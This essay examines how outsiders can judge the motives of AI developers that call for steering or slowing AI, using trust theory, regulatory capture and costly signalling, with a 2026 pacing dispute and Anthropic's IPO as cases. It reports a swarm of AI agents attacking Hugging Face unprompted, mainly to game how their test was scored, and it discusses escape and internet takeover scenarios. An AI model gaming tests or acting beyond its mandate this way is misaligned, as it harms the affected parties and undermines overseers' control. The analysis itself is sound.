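# Judging the motives of people and organisations that propose to steer advanced AI

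## What it means to trust an organisation that wants to steer AI

Several organisations that describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as dangerous also want a part in building it, or in writing the rules for those who do. In the 2000s they were mostly small research non-profits, such as the Singularity Institute. Companies with a safety mission came later. Technologists and investors founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with the stated goal of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. In 2021 several of its former employees founded Anthropic, which presents itself as an AI safety company. Both are now among the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, argue their companies' case in public and before governments.

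Organisations that want to steer AI ask the public to accept claims about danger, for instance that a future system could escape its makers' control. They also ask the public to accept safety decisions that companies mostly make in private, such as what tests a model must pass, whether it is fit for release and who may use it. They propose rules that would bind everybody, including their competitors, and in 2026 the proposals extended to slowing AI development. An outsider deciding whether to go along with any of this usually ends up asking whether to trust the people behind it, and that question is less clear than it sounds.

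### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude the public may have towards an organisation. The organisation is trustworthy if it is competent, well-intentioned and true to its word in the matter at hand. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued for considering trustworthiness before trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls trust the response and trustworthiness the thing people have to judge.

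People can trust someone who is not trustworthy. Clients of the American financier Bernie Madoff trusted him while he took billions of dollars from them over almost two decades, and more trust would only have enlarged their losses. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) use the case in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a briefing on corporations for the British Academy, where O'Neill sets the aim as "well placed trust and well placed mistrust". A campaign simply to raise or lower public confidence in an AI company would therefore miss the point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* lists, among the harms of misplaced mistrust, the loss of knowledge that one could have had from another person's testimony. People lose such knowledge when they dismiss a true warning because they dislike whoever gives it.

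People trust each other to do particular things, so the question "Do you trust Anthropic?" is incomplete. Someone might reasonably trust a company to report a test result accurately, but doubt its judgement of whether the result is good enough and want it to have no part in drafting laws.

O'Neill judges institutions by their honesty, competence and reliability. She does not think transparency is enough to apply these standards, because people with less time or knowledge often cannot understand or assess what is published. For example, a two-hundred-page safety report on a new model is of little use to most readers, even if it is public. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) similarly concedes that outsiders are poorly placed to tell whether AI developers follow the ethics principles they had adopted by then. This concession is somewhat more credible because several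 contributors worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

The same report compares AI with air travel, where passengers rely on a system of technology, norms, laws and institutions rather than on a manufacturer's advertised devotion to safety. Brundage and colleagues note that even this system sometimes fails, referring to the airline crashes of the time. Still, it means that passengers hardly need an opinion about the manufacturer's motives. People ask about the motives of AI developers in large part because AI has only pieces of such a system.

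### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives management research's standard account of what makes a party trustworthy. It begins by defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Under this definition, cooperation without vulnerability is not trust, and neither is merely being able to predict what someone will do. For example, an employee who knows that his boss always punishes people for reporting bad news can predict the boss's reaction, but he keeps bad news to himself because he doesn't trust the boss.

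They then name three qualities that lead people to trust someone: ability, benevolence and integrity. An invented case helps show what each means in AI. A company promises to hold back a new model if tests show that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company runs the tests, announces that the model has passed, and releases it. Nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

*Ability* means skill within a specific domain. The company may employ superb engineers but nobody who knows how a hostile biologist would question the model. In that case, its skill at training models is poor evidence of its skill at testing them.

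*Benevolence* is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the one who trusts, apart from any profit to itself. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a junior colleague for no reward. In the AI case, the people who decide on the release would be benevolent if they cared about the possible victims even when they gained nothing by it. The concept fits a company less well than a mentor, because a mentor is attached to one particular person, whereas a company that professes to serve humanity has no such tie to most of the people it affects. General goodwill towards billions of strangers is also much harder to observe, and a company may be good to its staff and customers without helping anyone else.

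*Integrity* means that the party holds to a set of principles that the person trusting it finds acceptable. A firm that faithfully pursues profit above all else has no integrity in this sense, except to someone who approves of that principle. For the invented company, integrity depends on whether it would keep the model back if the tests went badly in the week before a rival's launch. According to Mayer and colleagues, the evidence for integrity includes consistent past actions, credible reports from other people, and a match between words and deeds.

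Any of the three can fail while the others hold. If the company is honest and caring but its tests are bad, its announcement that the model passed is sincere but false. A subtler failure occurs when a company with skill and goodwill breaks its promise because it thinks everyone will benefit, reasoning that a reckless rival would otherwise win the market. People who believe the stakes are enormous may be especially open to that reasoning, since almost any promise seems minor in comparison.

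Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because it takes time and direct dealings to learn whether someone wishes you well. Most members of the public never get past that early stage with an AI company. They can mainly observe whether it has done what it said it would do.

People differ in their general readiness to trust, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a stable trait, so two careful readers of the same record may reasonably come to different conclusions. Their model synthesises earlier research into propositions for testing, and it describes one individual trusting another at work. Applying it to a company and a public of strangers is an analogy, though a workable one.

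### Hardin's account: interests that include one's own

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), quoted in InterPARES Trust's collection of definitions, the political theorist Russell Hardin says that I trust you because I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously in the matter at hand. You want our relationship to continue, so you "encapsulate my interests" in your own. This kind of trust doesn't require benevolence. On this view, the invented AI company tests its model carefully because it wants to keep selling to hospitals and wants governments to let it keep operating, and a weapons scandal would put both at risk.

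Basing trust on an organisation's interests appeals to outsiders because interests are easier to see than feelings. But this approach depends on the organisation having a reason to maintain a relationship with the people affected, and in AI that relationship is often missing. Customers can take their business elsewhere, but the people whom a weapon would harm may never have been customers, so they have nothing to withdraw. Even where a relationship exists, it restrains the company only while the company needs the other side. A developer with a large enough lead over its competitors and the state that regulates it might need other people's goodwill less, and these organisations themselves warn about leads of that kind.

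A common reassurance is that the leaders of AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. This differs from encapsulated interest, because the leaders would be protecting themselves and the public would benefit only as a side effect. Their self-interest gives them a reason to prevent only the outcomes they fear for themselves, and only to the extent that they believe in the danger. It does not protect the public from, for example, a future in which the leaders hold a great deal of power and are content with it.

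Philosophers also object to Hardin's account of trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has an interest in maintaining the relationship and serves most of their interests, so Hardin's account makes him trustworthy, but the women would disagree if they knew his motive. The entry concludes that Hardin has described reliability and that trustworthiness requires more.

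Some philosophers don't think trustworthiness requires a good motive. Margaret Urban Walker allows that a trustworthy person may act from pride in a role or fear of penalties, and Katherine Hawley holds that it is enough to do what one has undertaken to do, for whatever reason. This view has some appeal for someone who mainly wants AI to be safe, because a test that a company runs properly out of fear of lawsuits is still a proper test. But good behaviour that depends on such motives may not last when conditions change. If the employer lost interest in his staff, he might stop treating them decently, and they could not have predicted this from his past behaviour. Motives are useful to an outsider mostly as evidence of how an organisation will behave in situations that have not yet come up or that nobody else can observe.

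### Motive, incentive, belief and competence

Suppose the invented model turns out to help someone trying to make a weapon, and critics say the company never cared about safety. They may be right, but the release has at least four possible explanations.

Perhaps the leaders wanted the revenue and thought the tests were just for show. That is a matter of *motive*, or what people are trying to achieve. Perhaps they wanted to wait, but a rival was about to launch and their investors would not have accepted a delay. That is a matter of *incentive*, or what the situation rewards and punishes, whatever the people in it want. They may have held the *belief* that the risk was slight because an amateur could learn nothing from the model that wasn't in a good library. Or they may have lacked *competence*, and the test could not have caught the problem. An outsider sees the same release in every case,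 but the remedies have little in common. Replacing the leaders would not fix a badly designed test, for example, and hiring better testers would not help if the company ignores the results.

Arguments about AI companies often confuse a company's incentives, its motives and the soundness of its views. The most common mistake is to infer motive from incentive, by concluding that a company is lying because it would profit from being believed. An incentive shows what a purely self-interested party would do in that position, but not whether the company is such a party. A company's defenders err in its favour when they infer that a founder's views are sound because the founder is evidently sincere.

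Belief deserves particular care because it is not one of Mayer and colleagues' three qualities (at best it falls under ability, as good judgement). The case for a safety-minded AI company rests heavily on the belief that powerful AI is coming in any event and that it had better come from careful people. Joining the race may be benevolent if that belief is true, but if it is false, the same good intentions have led the company to add a competitor to a dangerous race. Proof that its people are sincere would not show whether the belief is true.

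Self-deception makes matters worse. The belief that careful people should lead AI development also brings those who hold it money, influence and interesting work. They can deceive themselves without lying to anyone or noticing it, by examining this welcome conclusion a little less carefully than they would an unwelcome one.

Competitive pressure can do harm even when everyone's beliefs are correct. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) treats beneficial AI as a possible collective action problem, in which well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices. For example, two developers might both prefer three months of testing. If either waits alone, it loses customers and staff to the other, so both test for one month, and each can truthfully say it would have liked longer. Brundage and colleagues hope that developers would feel less of this pressure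 if they could verify one another's claims, since each would know whether its rivals were cutting corners.

Rosenstock also warns against assuming an intention behind every misleading signal. A company's words and actions can give outsiders a false impression for many reasons, and sometimes nobody meant to convey anything. People who forget this turn every question about a claim into an accusation of bad faith. An outsider can judge a company too careless to rely on without thinking ill of anyone there.

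The people who shape a company's decisions have different motives. They include researchers who joined to prevent a disaster, investors who want a return, and sales staff with targets to meet, and the company's boards and trusts affect whose wishes prevail. A single executive can also have mixed motives, wanting to avert a catastrophe, get rich, be first and prove an old colleague wrong. While all these motives favour the same decision, nobody can tell which one is behind it, quite possibly including the executive. The difference shows when the stated goal conflicts with the other motives. The motive worry worth testing is therefore that an organisation would set its stated goal aside when keeping to it meant sacrificing other things its people want. Testing this does not require anyone to identify the organisation's one true purpose.

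To decide whether to trust an organisation that wants to steer AI, an outsider should first ask whether its claim requires trust or can be judged on the argument alone. If trust is needed, the outsider should examine the organisation's actions that required sacrifice, whether its conduct matches its promises, disagreement among its own people, its openness to outside scrutiny, and who can overrule its leaders. The Singularity Institute's record is an early case on which to try these checks before deciding when a worry about motives is warranted.

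## When motives matter and when the argument can be judged alone

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company publishes a mathematical proof that a certain safety method cannot work. Any competent mathematician can check the proof, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on what the company stands to gain. Now suppose he announces that an unreleased model tried to escape during a test. Nobody outside has seen the model or the logs, so the evidence is mostly his word, and it matters whether he would say such a thing if it were false. Finally, suppose he asks the government to let his company and two others decide when new models are safe to release. Nobody has made those decisions yet, so outsiders can't check them and have to guess how the companies would use the power.

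A speaker's motive matters when outsiders must take a claim on the speaker's word, or when the speaker asks for discretion over future decisions. If outsiders can check a claim for themselves, the motive has no bearing on whether it is true. Most public statements about AI mix these cases, so readers have to judge them claim by claim.

### Two fallacies and a fair discount

An *ad hominem* argument (Latin for "to the person") attacks a claim by attacking whoever makes it. With AI companies it usually takes the form "he would say that, he profits from it". This is a fallacy when it is a reply to an argument that anyone can check, because people with something to sell are sometimes right. The *genetic fallacy* is to judge an idea by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. He was right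 about the ring, even though daydreams are a very unreliable source of chemistry.

AI leaders commit these fallacies as well as being targets of them. In an earlier essay, Amodei described some of the people more worried than he is as "quasi-religious" and said their language was reminiscent of science fiction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this an ad hominem attack, and he was right about the label. But Amodei also complained that these people wanted extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which is a fair kind of criticism because readers can check the evidence.

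Discounting what an interested party says is not a fallacy when the evidence for a claim is that party's word, because the party's reliability is then part of the evidence. This is why lawyers ask expert witnesses who is paying them. To illustrate the size of the discount with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A tester with no stake in the matter would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 10 per cent where it isn't. If she raises it, the outsider's estimate should rise to about 47 per cent. A company that likes to sound powerful might raise the alarm in 90 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 80 per cent where it isn't, so its alarm should raise the estimate only to about 11 per cent.

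The company's alarm is very weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety either. It is fair to discount the alarm because the company has a financial motive. But someone who lowers their estimate of the danger to 2 per cent on hearing it, because the company is obviously after money, commits the fallacy of treating a motive as evidence that a claim is false.

Sometimes neither side of a dispute offers any evidence beyond its word. In August 2026 the technology investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this complete nonsense, as Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Baker didn't name his informants, and Anthropic would probably deny the remark whether or not Amodei had made it, so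 an outsider has little reason to become more or less confident that he did.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

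Amodei proposed three steps and did not ask anyone to stop training models. The first was to have outside evaluators work inside each company, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. The second was for companies in democratic countries to adopt common standards and limits on the rate of progress, partly with government support. The third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply fully endorsed the plan.

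Critics were quick to suspect the motives involved. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, had already accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, for example by keeping out competitors. Vice-President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging for regulation and thought it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. China's Global Times saw an American attempt at a "regulatory monopoly" directed at China.

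Others called the warnings hype, arguing that saying a system could kill everyone also implies that it is capable enough to do useful office work. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Tribune, that talk of existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) was distracting from present dangers, such as military systems that already help to kill people.

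When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations of self-serving rules and scare marketing. People will make the charge of regulatory capture against almost any rule that a leading company proposes, so we can learn little about this particular plan from the fact that they made it in September.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied in October that all these stories were "clearly false". He argued that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as concerned, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

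Critics and defenders were partly talking past each other, because the dispute contains three separate questions: whether the danger is real, whether the speaker believes in it, and whether the proposed remedy would serve the public. Someone can answer yes to any one of them and no to the others.

### Whether the danger is real

Alexander first argues that outsiders can't attribute a warning to a sales strategy if people who gain nothing from it also give it.

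His main evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has polled AI researchers since 2016. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the design. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, which were supposed to belong to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues in the field. It got 2,052 responses (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It ran the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026.

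In answer to one question, respondents estimated how likely future AI progress was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was about 18 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. But a quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less, and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. Richard Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. That fairly describes the numbers, though even a 1 per cent risk of extinction would be alarming in any other industry.

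These figures may be unrepresentative, because nine in ten of the people invited didn't take part and worried researchers may have been keener to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported this kind of concern about the 2023 edition, although Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they took significant steps to minimise and evaluate bias.

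The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Respondents in 2024 gave 2042 as the date by which there was an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the date when it would be possible to automate every occupation. A 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that many of them had no settled view. In a different study of over 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Portfolio notes that this doesn't contradict the survey, since a person can think a catastrophe quite possible and still worry more about other things from day to day.

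The survey doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. AI Impacts thinks it probably under-represents researchers at frontier developers, who publish less than they used to, and Alexander gives no figure for them. But he hardly needs the two groups to be equally concerned, because widespread worry among academics is enough to refute the theory that the companies made the danger up.

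The experts Alexander names need a little more care. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, and both now campaign about the danger. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Alexander also cites Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Christiano was on OpenAI's board by November 2026 and is married to Ajeya Cotra, another leading voice of alarm. People who have the same friends and read the same things may make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers.

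Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, isn't worried. He also runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Alexander notes. Anyone who thinks Amodei's company is no reason to dismiss his views should judge LeCun's views by the same standard.

Expert opinion is still testimony, and it is better to look at the evidence behind it where possible. OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so readers don't have to rely on Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the two groups found roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined in, mainly to learn how their test was being scored and to get round it. The claim that a later swarm could take over the internet is a forecast, so readers can judge it only by its reasoning.

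Amodei's other reason, the acceleration, is harder to check because the companies hold most of the relevant data. On 5 November METR published a report on Anthropic after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there. From scores on well-specified tests, they concluded that development was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could help competitors. That may well be true, but readers still have to take the central finding on trust from a group that depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

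### Whether the leaders believe it

Alexander's second argument is about Amodei's sincerity. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worked mainly on safety. He was already afraid of an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

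This is good evidence, and it rules out the crudest version of the hype charge, at least in Amodei's case. He can't have invented the worry in 2013 to sell a product that nobody had built.

What Amodei said in 2013 shows that his worry is old, but it does less to explain why he is only now calling for a slowdown. He writes in the same essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He says that the acceleration and the Hugging Face attack changed his mind. A cynic would say that Anthropic now has a lead to protect and a stock listing to prepare. Amodei's 2013 remarks can't settle which explanation is right, and both sets of reasons may have influenced him.

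The third argument, that the plots would be stupid, also concerns the leaders' motives. It works best against the hype theory. Warning customers that your product might kill them is an odd way to advertise it, and some of the immediate effects were bad for business. Bradley Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that global markets dipped on the Monday after the companies endorsed a slowdown. In a Politico poll that week, 48 per cent of Americans wanted to suspend the development of advanced AI and 31 per cent wanted to continue it, according to Kommersant's *Politico* report. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic days before the essay, even claimed that executives tone down their fears for the press.

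The argument is much weaker against the capture theory. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the big companies were using safety to build a moat around themselves, and that it was "genius". He may be wrong, but the strategy he describes isn't dumb. Intelligent people also pursue foolish strategies fairly often, so a plan's foolishness is only modest evidence that nobody is following it.

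Baker, who had attacked Amodei in August, wrote in September that Amodei was surely sincere, and that the proposals would also be good for Amodei's business in the long run. When an opponent concedes someone's sincerity, that is some evidence of it. But Baker was still not persuaded, because he did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence", however well they meant.

### Whether the remedy serves the public

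In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Firms want the state to give them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and help them fix prices. They often succeed because a regulation may be worth millions to each firm but cost each voter only a few dollars, so only the firms organise.

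Stigler's theory applies equally to firms that sincerely believe in the rules that benefit them, so Alexander's evidence of sincerity doesn't refute the charge of regulatory capture.

The theory could plausibly apply to AI. Expensive mandatory tests could keep out new companies. Restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would hold back a cheap substitute. An agreement among leading companies to slow down resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally challenging. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Rivals may not agree to slow down without that assurance, but it also fits the complaint of Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley that a slowdown could keep the current leaders ahead.

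Amodei had answered the general charge in August. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. This is the right kind of answer because anyone can check the proposals for the exemptions, but the exemptions may not fully meet the objection. They protect a small company, but it loses that protection at about the point where it begins to threaten the leaders. A speed limit on only the most advanced developers would let others catch up, whereas a limit on everyone would tend to preserve the existing order.

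Even a rule that favours big companies may be worth having. Kahn points out that San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, and that chains probably find the rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but that the public is still better off with food safety laws. Opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much competition would survive in AI. But Kahn is still right that a benefit to incumbents is one drawback of a rule, to be weighed against the harm the rule prevents.

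Sacks thinks the companies want government regulation, but other critics suspect Amodei of the opposite. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, suggests in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* that the companies may be trying to pre-empt regulation. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, observes that they haven't asked for more oversight from that centre and would rather choose their own evaluators. Self-interest can explain either course, so we can't judge which remedy is better by guessing at motives. Ramos welcomes a slowdown but wants governments to build an independent oversight body, because she thinks companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts. Her argument applies to sincere companies as well as cynical ones.

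The AI Impacts survey does not support defenders of the plan either. Asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent of researchers chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Those answers predate the events of 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and almost 40 per cent favoured slowing development of the most advanced systems. That sample is too small and too different from the earlier survey's to show a trend.

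The distraction charge also belongs under this question, since it is about which problems deserve attention first. The survey gives the critics some support, as 83 per cent of the researchers who answered expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, against 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. But the Associated Press listed uncontrolled hacking among the problems that the warnings distract from, and Amodei had made a hacking incident one of his two reasons for slowing down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and considers the danger extreme, makes his own version of the charge, which is that all the talk dissipates the political will to do something about the danger.

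The proposal has become more specific since October. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. A statute would depend less on the companies' goodwill than a voluntary arrangement would, and lawyers and competitors could check its text for provisions that favour incumbents.

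Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic's good example has more influence when the company is in the lead, although he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Outsiders can question that reasoning without deciding whether he is honest. Mowshowitz (2026) does so in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he complains that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's shares in Anthropic have no bearing on the strength of that complaint.

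## Which actions tell sincere and self-interested developers apart

If the founders of one AI company wanted to prevent a catastrophe and the founders of another wanted to be rich and important, an outsider who watched both companies for five years might not be able to tell which was which. Both would say that safety comes first. Both would raise billions of dollars, because training frontier models is expensive. They would compete for the same researchers and court the same officials, since a new law could help or ruin either of them.

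Evidence is diagnostic if it is more likely to come from a company that is sincere about its stated goal than from a self-interested one, or the reverse. A funding round is hardly ever diagnostic, because both kinds of company would raise the money. Outsiders have to look for choices that the two would make differently.

### Structural power-seeking

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about his own field while he was working at OpenAI. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, favouring people who share its worries when giving out jobs and grants, and keeping research secret. He did not claim that the individuals are selfish or that their strategies are wrong. Someone who takes a government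 job purely because she fears a catastrophe still gives the community an ally in government.

Ngo thought the AI safety community gathers power more than most advocacy groups do, for reasons that have little to do with greed. Its members tend to judge actions by their results, and power helps with nearly any result. Many also believe the rest of the world will act too late. Outsiders respond mainly to the community's growing power and less to its explanation. Ngo considered this a useful habit, because people who want power often find a good argument for it afterwards.

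One objection to Ngo's description is that it fits almost anyone who gets anything done. A cancer charity also raises money, lobbies ministers and recruits students. Ngo admitted that nobody achieves much without some power-seeking, so his claim depends on the AI safety community doing more of it than others. He gave reasons for believing this but no measurements. The argument that power should go to careful people doesn't help an outsider tell sincere developers from self-interested ones, since both would make it.

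Ngo advised putting more effort into informing the public and into mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated. A developer that follows this advice gives up something a self-interested one would want to keep.

### How an action becomes a signal

Rosenstock analyses this kind of problem with signalling theory, a branch of game theory. In the simplest model, a sender sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and sends one of two messages to a receiver, who can't see the coin and has to guess. The messages have no meaning at first, but if both players benefit from a correct guess, they will normally learn by trial and error which message goes with which side.

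Customers, employees, regulators and rivals can't directly see whether an AI company would put safety first when that is expensive, but they can treat anything it visibly does as a signal. A self-interested company wants them to believe it would, whether or not that is true. If companies can say they would put safety first without giving anything up, they will all say it, and the claim won't help anyone tell them apart. Rosenstock points out that a set of ethics principles may be written sincerely and still be useless as a guide to what the company will do.

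Receivers do better with signals that are hard to fake. When a Thomson's gazelle sees a predator it jumps high, which is difficult for a gazelle that isn't agile. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have them too. A safety technique that other laboratories can run for themselves is harder to fake than a page of principles. Where a signal is easy to fake, Rosenstock explains, requiring a sacrifice to send it can serve the same purpose, as long as honest senders can still bear it.

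### The condition for a costly signal

Suppose an action, such as delaying a new model, costs a developer *c* and brings it a reputational benefit *b*, which includes any customers, recruits and official goodwill it gains by looking responsible. A sincere developer also values the safety benefit, at *m*. All three amounts are in the same units, say hundreds of millions of dollars.

The self-interested developer receives *b* and pays *c*, so it won't act if *b* is less than *c*. The sincere developer receives *b* + *m* and pays *c*, so it will act if *c* is at most *b* + *m*. The action separates the two only if both statements hold:

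*b* < *c* ≤ *b* + *m*

An action that meets this condition is a costly signal, because a self-interested party would not find it worth the price.

| *c* | *b* | *m* | Self-interested developer's net gain (*b* − *c*) | Sincere developer's net gain (*b* + *m* − *c*) | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | −1.5 | +1.5 | Only the sincere one |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 | +0.5 | +3.5 | Both |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | −3.5 | −0.5 | Neither |

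When *b* is 0.5, an outsider who sees the delay can conclude that the developer is sincere. When *b* is 2.5, even a self-interested developer gains more from the delay than it loses, so the outsider learns nothing about the developer's sincerity.

If the delay costs 4, even the sincere developer keeps training, so its failure to delay isn't evidence of bad motives. A sincere developer might also value the delay at only 1 because it expects its rivals to overtake it in the meantime. With *b* at 0.5, it would then gain 1.5 from a delay that costs 2, so it would carry on, just as the self-interested developer does.

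Outside pressure also changes the calculation. If a regulator would fine any developer 2 for refusing to delay, avoiding the fine is worth 2 to both developers. The self-interested one now gains 2.5 from a delay that costs 2, so it would delay too, and delaying no longer tells the two apart.

An effective signal tends to stop working because *b* depends on what receivers think the action means. Once they notice that only sincere developers delay their models, they reward delays more generously, *b* rises from 0.5 towards 2.5, and self-interested developers start delaying models too. The first company to pause therefore gives outsiders more information than the fifth. Rosenstock relates this weakening of the signal to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. In a well-known story, British colonial officials offered a bounty for dead cobras and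 people began to breed them.

Nobody can measure *b*, *c* and *m* for a real company. But an outsider can ask what the company gave up by taking an action, who gained from it and whether anyone forced the company to take it. The same questions apply to individuals, such as employees who gave up shares to speak freely.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. These are reliable figures from a completed sale.

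The company's total value is less certain. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, gives about $2 trillion, which was roughly right when trading opened at $111.50. The shares closed at $97.17. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives a value of $1.3 trillion at the closing price, or $1.8 trillion including shares people have a right to but don't yet hold. It also reports that Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 per cent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, an average of over $21 billion each.

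Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. This figure is fairly dependable because it comes from the company's S-1, the registration document for a US listing, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the same document shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that most of this loss was an accounting effect, because Anthropic's rising value increased its liability for notes that investors could convert into shares. He reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same months.

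Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that many of these costs are fixed, while most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use the models. If a long pause sent customers to a rival, Anthropic would lose that revenue but still have to pay the fixed costs.

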